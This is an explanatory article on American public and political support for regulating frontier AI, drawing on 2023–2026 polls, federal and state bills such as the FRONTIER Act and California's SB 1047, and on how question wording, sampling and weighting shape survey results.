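# Public and political support for AI development under safety constraints

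## What does it mean to support AI development under safety constraints?

Supporting AI development under safety constraints means believing that companies should continue to build advanced artificial intelligence, but that binding rules should limit how they build and release it. These rules might require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, or let outside reviewers examine their work. Supporters oppose both leaving the industry alone and halting AI development. Most proposals target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so they affect only a handful of companies.

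In the United States, polls find that large majorities support AI development under safety constraints. Congress has nonetheless passed no comprehensive AI law, and two of the three speakers at a Washington panel in December 2026 doubted that it would pass one within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). This gap is harder to understand because "safety constraints" can mean either a published report or a government veto, and "support" can mean either a survey answer or a vote.

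### From no rules to a permanent ban

| Policy | What it means for a frontier developer | Safety-constrained development? |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Only general law applies, and whoever misuses a model answers for it | No |
| Voluntary commitments | The company promises tests or disclosure and may drop the promise | No, because nothing binds it |
| Mandatory testing and disclosure | The company must test, publish and report, but needs no permission to release | Yes |
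| Government power to block a release | An agency can withhold approval or order a stop | Yes, if a developer can realistically get approval |
| Pause | Work above some level of capability stops, for a term or until someone meets a condition | Disputed |
| Permanent ban | Nobody may ever build the forbidden kind of system | Not for that kind; disputed where other advanced AI continues |

Even without special rules for AI, some law still applies. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US nonprofit that polls on AI and campaigns for caution, presented this option to respondents as making users responsible for any illegal use of a model and placing no extra duty on its producer (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). The alternative is to act before anything goes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence*, Voice of the People's briefing for survey respondents, gave the example of new drugs, which must pass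 a series of tests before anyone can sell them.

Support for voluntary commitments falls outside the definition because someone can welcome them and still oppose making any of them compulsory. Such commitments can involve real testing. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes voluntary agreements that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, has signed with developers to evaluate models for national security risks.

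Mandatory testing and disclosure is the mildest policy that clearly qualifies. The main federal example is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would make frontier developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). An earlier draft required an audit every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It counted a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute, in certain ways, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The draft also required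 companies to disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, but this duty alone would not have stopped them from releasing a model with an alarming assessment.

U.S. bills that would let the government keep an AI model off the market differ on whether developers may release one by default. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, a developer could not deploy an advanced model commercially until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The FRONTIER Act would allow release unless the Secretary of Commerce intervenes, and it limits that emergency power to cases of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*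 (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have tools it can use well before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Where the borders are disputed

A pause can be compatible with continued AI development, depending on how it ends. In AIPI's January 2025 poll, the option labeled "Ban" made it illegal "for the time being" to build systems larger than existing ones, but allowed developers to build more powerful systems once research had proved them safe. The rival option, "Safety mandates", let a company release its most advanced models only after a government board had certified that it had accounted for extreme risks. Both options require evidence of safety, but the "ban" requires it before anyone builds the model and the "mandates" before release. A respondent who cares mainly about that evidence could reasonably pick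 either, so choosing the "ban" does not make her an opponent of AI development.

The same reasoning counts against the stricter kind of licensing. If no developer can meet the safety criteria, a licensing law is a ban in practice. Whether it is one depends on how hard the criteria would be to meet, and survey questions almost never give respondents enough detail to judge that.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined several of these policies in one bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill's backers arguably support safety-constrained development, because work on advanced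 AI short of superintelligence would resume under federal review.

The case against counting support for *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as support for AI development under safety constraints rests on how broadly the bill defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* notes that the leading companies are openly racing toward expert-level or superhuman AI, so the bill would forbid what they are trying to build. It seems better to record a backer of the bill as holding two views, support for a ban on superintelligence and support for binding rules on all other AI, than to put both under one label. The institute's headline combines the two in the phrase "regulation or prohibition".

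### Four things "support" can mean

People can support the same policy in very different ways. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the survey research, warns that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into action. For a political question, four kinds of support are worth distinguishing.

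Support can mean approving a policy in a survey, where a pollster describes a proposal and asks whether the respondent supports or opposes it. In July 2023, 64% of voters supported a package of licenses, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced AI, according to AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*. They did not have to give anything up to say yes, or weigh the package against anything else they might want.

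Support can mean **preferring AI development under safety constraints despite its drawbacks**. Pollsters measure this by naming a drawback or by using a forced choice, a question that makes respondents pick between stated options. AIPI's January 2025 poll asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies both with and without drawbacks. When the question only described the standards, 68% were in favor and 9% against. When respondents also read that such requirements were burdensome and would deter innovation, 64% sided with the supporters and 15% with the critics. Support fell only slightly, though reading about a drawback is very different from experiencing it.

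Supporting AI development under safety constraints can mean voting on it. This depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Salience differs from intensity, which is how strongly someone holds a view. A voter can "strongly support" safety tests and still choose a candidate on taxes. Polls can measure salience only indirectly. AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* showed voters unattributed quotes from politicians and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Quotes about responsible regulation did best. But those voters were judging a candidate on AI alone, so the results don't show how much AI would matter against other issues in an election.

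Some people act on their support by donating, phoning a legislator's office, protesting, or publicly endorsing a proposal. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would restrict their employers. Few people take such action on any issue, but politicians can see who does.

People can support AI safety rules in a poll without voting for them or campaigning for them. For example, a hypothetical nurse in Pennsylvania might tell a pollster in May that she strongly supports mandatory safety tests for frontier AI, and that she would still want them if they delayed a useful diagnostic tool at her hospital by a year. In November, she might vote for a congressional candidate who opposes the tests over one who favors them, because the first has promised to save the hospital's funding. She might also never have given money to an AI campaign,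 called her representative about AI or gone to a protest.

Dana sincerely approves of the tests and accepts a cost for them, so a pollster is right to count her as a supporter. But she has not voted on the issue or acted for it, so the new member of Congress, who won her vote while opposing the tests, has no reason to reconsider. If many voters are like Dana, a country could report 70% support for safety rules and still elect a legislature that ignores them.

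### Samples, voters and super PACs

A claim about what "Americans" want depends on whom the pollster reached. A representative sample resembles the whole population closely enough that its answers can stand in for everyone's. To get one, pollsters can choose households at random. AP-NORC's *June 2024 Methodology* (2024) describes a panel whose recruiters did this, giving each US household they selected a known probability of selection, and then contacted the households by mail, email, telephone or in person.

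A cheaper method is to survey people who have signed up for online panels, then weight the results by counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) used this method and found that likely voters preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster measures, so the results may still be biased if people who join online panels differ from the population in some other way, such as how they feel about technology.

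Some polls cover all adults, while others cover only registered voters or likely voters. Likely voters are people the pollster expects to vote, usually because they voted before or say they will. Pollsters use different criteria to identify them, so two polls of likely voters may cover somewhat different groups.

People and companies can support a policy by giving money to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. This kind of support doesn't need a popular following, since one rich donor or company can outspend thousands of ordinary people.

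### Who can make AI law in the United States

Congress and state legislatures can both pass laws on AI. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can use this power to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws, which is called preemption.

The distinction between regulating AI's development and regulating its use matters because states have already passed AI laws. California, Colorado, Texas and Utah all have rules for the private sector, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Texas requires health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with consumers, and it bans the development of AI that encourages suicide or crime. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws on fraud and child protection,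 and local control over where data centers go, as Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. Such a federal law could override some of Texas's AI rules and leave the others in force.

Only Congress can preempt state AI laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) notes, though Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" ones. Congress can also choose how much to preempt. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. By November Trahan was proposing "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

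A person's view of preemption is therefore weak evidence of their view of safety rules. They might favor it because they want one strong national standard, or because they want no standard at all. Keith reported that the speakers on the December 2026 panel, who included an industry representative and a privacy advocate, all agreed that AI needs more oversight, but they disagreed about whether federal law should override state laws.

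### The origin of the "third way"

The claim that Americans want AI development to continue under safety constraints, rather than stop or go unregulated, goes back to early polling by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). Daniel Colson founded AIPI in 2023, and it commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters that July. In its release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. It also acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political topics.

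In these first polls, voters tended to approve of restrictions on AI when asked about them one at a time, including restrictions that amounted to stopping development. About half of the voters in the July survey supported a legally mandated pause on AI research, and only a quarter opposed it. In September 2023, 63% of respondents told YouGov that regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. These results did not yet show a preference for a middle path between stopping AI development and leaving it unrestricted.

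In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute presented voters with four approaches to AI, ranging from a pause to free development. *New Poll*, the institute's release, reports that 80% preferred a middle path of mandatory safety measures with a government board to certify new models, while 24% preferred self-regulation. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot come from a question that allowed only one answer. The 80% is safer to read as the share who approved of mandatory safety measures than as the share who chose them over the other approaches.

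In TIME that summer, Colson concluded that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option", that voters also thought it risky to give industry free rein, and that they overwhelmingly wanted "some third way". The poll results in the article support this less strongly than the quote suggests. The main question asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible, and did not offer stopping as an option. In another question, 50% wanted the US to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, which seems close to stopping development.

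Better evidence came in January 2025, when AIPI asked voters to choose between the options in pairs. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that voters preferred safety mandates to a ban by 58% to 20% and to no regulation by 73% to 7%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%. That ordering fits Colson's claim, but AIPI wrote the options, and AI Impacts noted when it collected the 2023 polls that AIPI is a pro-caution advocacy organization. The "ban" was also temporary, while the mandates would let a government board keep a model off the market.

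## How many people want safety rules for AI, and who are they?

About two-thirds of American adults want more regulation of AI, and roughly one in ten want less. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. 65% answered too little and 8% too much (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). In October, Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some questions produce higher numbers. In March, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News (2026) that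 it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

The share of people who oppose AI regulation varies less between polls than the share who support it. Four pollsters asked different questions, and each found that about a tenth of the public wanted little regulation, none, or less than there is. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a polling firm's survey of registered voters, found that 57% wanted significant regulation, 34% wanted some and 9% wanted minimal regulation. In December 2025, about one in ten voters told Fox News that nobody should regulate AI.

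None of these questions quite measures support for developing AI under safety constraints, because someone who wants to ban AI permanently would also say that the government has done too little. Verasight came closer in June 2026 by asking about particular rules. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% of adults supported making companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

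Those figures probably overstate how many people have a settled opinion. The published answers on disclosure add up to 100% with no one undecided, but when Verasight asked the same respondents about the industry's own proposals, a third said they were unsure or lacked information. A more cautious estimate would count only people who strongly support each rule. By that measure, about half of American adults support binding rules for frontier developers, with 55% for disclosure, 53% for independent review and 45% for the power to block a release.

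Many polls ask about the pace of AI instead. In September, 64% of adults told AP-NORC, the polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, that AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, published in the Los Angeles Times. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The share was much lower, 44%, in an April poll for the news outlet POLITICO, though "too quickly" was still the most common answer. These numbers are only indirect evidence of support for rules, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not trust the government to slow it down.

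| Survey | Dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | December 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
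| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults | Is the government "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not"? | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults | Same question as in February and March | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
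| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026 | 1,690 adults | Do you support or oppose each of these rules for the most powerful systems? | 89% support disclosure, 89% independent review, 80% power to block |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

### What changed and what did not

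Between 2025 and 2026, expectations of harm from AI grew faster than the demand for rules. In April 2025, 44% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and by March 2026, 55% said so. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Few optimists seem to have changed sides, since the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. The share with no opinion fell more, from 18% to 11%.

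Over the same eleven months, the share of people who told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose by only 5 points, from 69% to 74%. Navigator Research found a 6-point rise in the share wanting more regulation between December 2025 and October 2026, and Annenberg found a 2.5-point rise in about four months. The polls asked different questions, and one of the changes is too small to tell from chance, but each rise averages roughly half a point a month.

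The Annenberg result deserves some weight because most of the respondents, 1,241 people, took part in both waves. Annenberg's August 2026 topline gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in the share answering "too little" of between a 2-point fall and a 7-point rise, so demand for regulation may not have changed. The survey could detect a real shift, though, since opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain.

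One likely reason growing pessimism adds so little to the demand for rules is that many people wanted rules before they turned pessimistic. In the first Annenberg wave, 57% of those who expected AI's effects to be equally good and bad said the government had done too little. If people who gave that answer later decide that AI will be mostly harmful, their answer on regulation stays the same.

It's also unclear how far back the growing pessimism goes. Quinnipiac's series starts in April 2025, which may have been a low point for worry about AI. In a longer series that Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

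Other polls disagree even about whether worry about AI is rising or falling. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years before. But *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on technology policy, reports that the share of people who feel worried by AI fell over three years to around four in ten. This evidence is too weak to show that Americans are steadily turning against AI.

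### How much party matters

In the first Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Shawn Patterson Jr., who analyzed the survey, concluded that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". That is true in the sense that majorities of both parties held this view, but the share was 24 points higher among Democrats.

The gap between the parties varies with the question and is widest when pollsters ask whether the government is doing enough. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said it was not, a difference of 29 points. With a Republican president in office, the question is partly about his performance, which gives Republicans a reason to say the government is doing enough and Democrats a reason to say it isn't.

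Democrats and Republicans differ less when asked what should happen. Among the registered voters Verasight surveyed, 65% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted significant regulation. Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. When Fox News asked in May whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest.

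In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, as Labow noted. These answers are compatible, because a Republican can think AI is moving at about the right speed and also want the government to make sure people stay in charge of it.

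The kind of question can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov (2026) also asked about pace, in late May, and found almost no gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. The issue may have become more partisan over the summer. By the time of the AP-NORC poll, President Trump had spoken out against slowing AI down, and some Republicans may have followed him. Or YouGov's sign-up panel and AP-NORC's randomly recruited one may have reached different kinds of Republicans. One of the pollsters would have to repeat its own question to show which explanation is right.

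There are other signs that the parties' views of AI are drifting apart. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. In April, 53% of Republicans told Fox News they had a favorable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one.

AI regulation is still less partisan than most national issues. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The question names two party leaders, so it would produce a large gap on almost any subject.

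Results for independents are less consistent. They were less likely than Republicans to want more regulation in Navigator's poll (56%), yet 80% of them told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough. In Annenberg's February and March survey, the share of independents who thought the government had done too little is 72% in the center's release but 61% in its later topline. The original *AI Topline* (2026) counted 115 independents and the later one counts 162, which suggests that the center changed how it sorted people into parties. Samples this small can't support firm conclusions.

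Among Trump voters, the main divide is between those who identify as MAGA and those who don't. According to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out, though such principles might not be binding. Asked to choose between making AI safe even if China moves faster and beating China even with fewer safeguards, 54% of non-MAGA Trump voters chose safety, while MAGA voters split 42% to 42%.

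Republicans may also judge a rule by who proposes it. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI rules, commissioned a survey of 750 Republican voters. They read that Trump was considering a plan to let the federal government test advanced AI for national security risks before release. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 47% supported the plan strongly and 30% somewhat. No respondents read about the plan without Trump's name, so the survey can't show how much his name mattered.

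### Worried groups and groups that want rules

Groups that worry more about AI are not always much more likely to want the government to regulate it. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but similar shares of women (75%) and men (72%) said the government was not doing enough to regulate it.

Income follows the same pattern. Richer people seem to expect more from AI without wanting it any less regulated. In households earning under $50,000, 60% of people expected more harm than good, compared with 41% in households earning over $200,000. When asked about regulation, 74% of the lower-income group and 75% of the higher-income group said "not enough."

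People with a four-year college degree were less likely than others to expect harm from AI in their daily lives (51% vs. 58%) but more likely to say the government was doing too little (80% vs. 71%). Quinnipiac's figures don't show why. Graduates may know more about what the government has and hasn't done, or they may be more likely to be Democrats.

People who use AI a lot are much more optimistic about it, but most of them also want more regulation. In June and July 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month told Annenberg that AI's effect on the country over ten years would be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate it. In the first wave, 43% of people who expected AI's impact to be very positive still wanted the government to do more, so fear can't be the only reason people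 support rules.

Young adults are more pessimistic than older adults about AI's effects, but in several surveys they are less insistent on rules. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Yet in May, 69% of voters under 30 told Fox News that regulating AI was urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Verasight found that 47% of adults under 30 strongly supported mandatory disclosure of safety tests, compared with 63% of those 65 and over.

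Young people's preferences about who should oversee AI may explain part of this. In December, voters under 30 leaned toward letting the tech industry monitor its own AI, while those 65 and over preferred Congress, according to Fox News. Someone who is anxious about AI but has little faith in Congress might well hesitate to call federal regulation urgent.

That explanation doesn't fit every survey. In Annenberg's second wave, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those aged 65 and over said the government had done too little. Annenberg interviewed only 213 people under 30, so its figure for them could easily be off by 8 or 9 points. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about AI's pace than those aged 60 and over, while YouGov found adults under 45 slightly less concerned than older adults. It would be unwise to base a campaign on any claim about what young Americans think of AI rules.

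Support for regulation varies more clearly with voting habits. Verasight matched its April respondents to official voting records. Among 2024 primary voters, 71% wanted significant regulation of AI, the highest share of any group in the survey. The share was 59% among those who voted in the general election and 50% among registered voters who did not vote. Verasight infers that polls of all adults may understate the pressure on politicians. That would follow only if AI were an important issue to these voters, which Verasight did not ask about.

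### Whom people trust to make the rules

Americans want rules for AI but have little confidence in either major party or Trump on the issue. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Only about half of the people who identify with a party preferred their own party on AI. 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 67% disapproved.

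Polls that don't offer "neither" as an answer hide this distrust. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, but AP-NORC's result suggests that many of those voters would have chosen "neither" if they could.

In an earlier Fox News poll, 63% of voters also lacked confidence in the ability of the federal government as a whole to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Yet when Annenberg asked people in early 2026 to choose between the federal government and the states, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure. In POLITICO's May poll, Trump voters also favored the federal government over the states, by 59% to 24%, slightly more than Harris voters did. Many people apparently want the federal government to regulate AI even though they expect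 it to do so badly.

Companies face a different kind of suspicion, about their motives. In Verasight's June survey, 43% of adults said the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15% thought the two motives were equal. In May, 78% of respondents told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, but 71% also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

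Still, companies often come first when pollsters ask who should be responsible for AI safety. In Verasight's April survey, 43% named the companies developing the technology, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. In a May Fox News poll, 54% of voters gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. But "responsible" can mean having a duty as well as having authority. People hold a carmaker responsible for its brakes without wanting it to run the official inspection. When Verasight asked in June who should have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies, while 35% weren't sure.

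Many people have no firm view on such questions. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge whether a particular Anthropic model was safe. Of those asked, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation, 30% trusted the government more, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. In a Quinnipiac poll, 46% said they didn't know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% said those leaders did not and 5% said they did.

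Oversight that seems independent of both parties and of the industry is the most popular option. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. In a Harris Poll and HarrisX survey for a Harvard center, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). But under most of the proposals in Congress, politicians would choose the experts and appoint the agency's members, and 39% of Americans trust neither party's politicians.

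## How far do the answers depend on the question and the sample?

In August 2024, two pollsters surveyed California voters about a week apart on Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill. One found 65% in favor and the other 28%, according to The American Prospect, a political magazine. Both interviewed about 1,000 people, and chance almost never produces a 37-point gap between samples of that size. Most of the gap came from how the pollsters described the bill.

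### Opinions formed during the survey

The wording of a question matters most when people have not thought about the subject before. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them gave different answers to the same policy question each time, with no sign that anything had changed their minds. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered because an interviewer wanted an answer. He later called such answers "non-attitudes".

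For its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,000 Californians in July how their state legislators should vote on the bill. Of these, 47% said for it, 15% said against it and 38% weren't sure. The institute then asked the same people whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and reported no "not sure" answers. On this question, 60% called the bill just right and 25% called it not aggressive enough. So more than a third of the sample rated the bill's strictness without being sure how legislators should vote on it.

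People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The technology industry group TechNet commissioned *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a November survey of 1,978 registered voters. It asked whether they agreed with eleven statements about AI rules, nearly all favorable to a single national standard, and between 60% and 71% agreed with each statement. In June 2026, AIPI got between 82% and 86% agreement with each of its three statements. The standard check is to give half the sample the opposite statement, but neither sponsor published results from such a check.

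Another way to get a large majority is to offer **alternatives of unequal appeal**. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked voters to choose between keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" and giving developers "the freedom to innovate", and 71% chose the first and 17% the second. A government could do both, so the answers reveal little about what voters would give up. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy or not enough. It found that 78% said too much and 6% not enough, but it didn't offer "about right" as an answer.

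Question order can also change answers, and TechNet's poll gives a rough idea of how much. It asked voters twice whether they preferred one national policy or fifty state ones. In between, they answered a dozen questions, most of which presented state laws as a burden on startups or an advantage for China. The share choosing a national policy rose from 71% to 75%. That is a small change after so many one-sided questions, but voters had already answered questions about foreign competition and the value of a national standard before they were first asked to choose.

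Some people in online surveys click without reading. Suppose a tenth of a sample picks at random among three answers. Those picks add about 3 points to each answer's share, which makes little difference to a majority of 78% but could account for much of a minority of 8%. For its May 2026 survey, AP-NORC deleted 107 interviews from people who had skipped at least half the questions, finished in less than a third of the median time, or given the same answer all the way down every grid. AIPI instead kept people who failed its attention checks but gave their answers less weight.

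### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error measures only how far a result might differ from the true figure because of who happened to be sampled, so it doesn't account for any of these problems. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or 0.98/√n.

Annenberg interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, so its simple margin is 0.98/√1330, or 2.7 points. The published margin is larger because Annenberg weighted its sample. Weighting makes results less stable because a few heavily weighted people can move the total. The **design effect** is the factor by which weighting and other features of the survey increase the variance. Annenberg's was 1.68, which multiplies the margin by √1.68, or about 1.3, and gives 3.5 points. Its 1,330 interviews were about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample.

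AIPI reported a margin of error of 4.2 points for the 1,007 likely voters it surveyed in June 2026. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points. The published margin is 1.36 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 1.85 (1.36 squared) and makes the survey about as precise as a random sample of 540 people. One reason is the weighting, which can be seen in the AI Policy Institute (2026) crosstabs, where answers are broken down by group. The institute weighted both the 55 Hispanic respondents and the 185 Black respondents to represent 11% of voters, so each Hispanic respondent counted as about two people and each Black respondent as about 0.6.

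Some pollsters leave the design effect out of the margin of error, which makes their surveys look more precise than others of the same size. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported a margin of 3.09 points on 1,005 interviews, exactly what the formula gives without a design effect. *National Survey of American Adults* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026), a University of Massachusetts Lowell survey of 1,000 adults, included the design effect and reported 4.05 points. AIPI's July 2024 survey of 1,000 Californians had a margin of 5.2 points, which implies a design effect of 2.8.

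For AIPI's polls, even the larger margin is optimistic, because the formula applies to random samples and AIPI uses sign-up panels. AIPI defends its method by citing a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated a set of AIPI's questions word for word and got similar results. This is good evidence that AIPI's panel isn't unusual. But YouGov also uses a sign-up panel, so the test could not reveal a bias that such panels share.

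### Rival polls on one California bill

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans and take precautions against catastrophic harm. Supporters and opponents both commissioned or promoted polls while the legislature, and then Governor Gavin Newsom, considered the bill, which Newsom eventually vetoed. Three of the polls were published with their full wording.

| | AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | Rosenblatt, August 2024 | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September 2024 |
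|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took no appropriate precautions | Create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI; potentially fine small startups tens of millions of dollars | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
| Case for the bill | Future AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Future AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
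| Case against the bill | Red tape would push companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers | Companies would leave, taking investment and jobs | Power would concentrate in fewer companies, and open-source AI would suffer |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

Rosenblatt's question is the least fair of the three. It never mentioned safety, and it came straight after a question telling voters that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. It also misled them about who would pay. The bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, as The American Prospect pointed out, which excludes almost all small startups. The California Chamber of Commerce, which promoted the poll, replied that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill,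 complained that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

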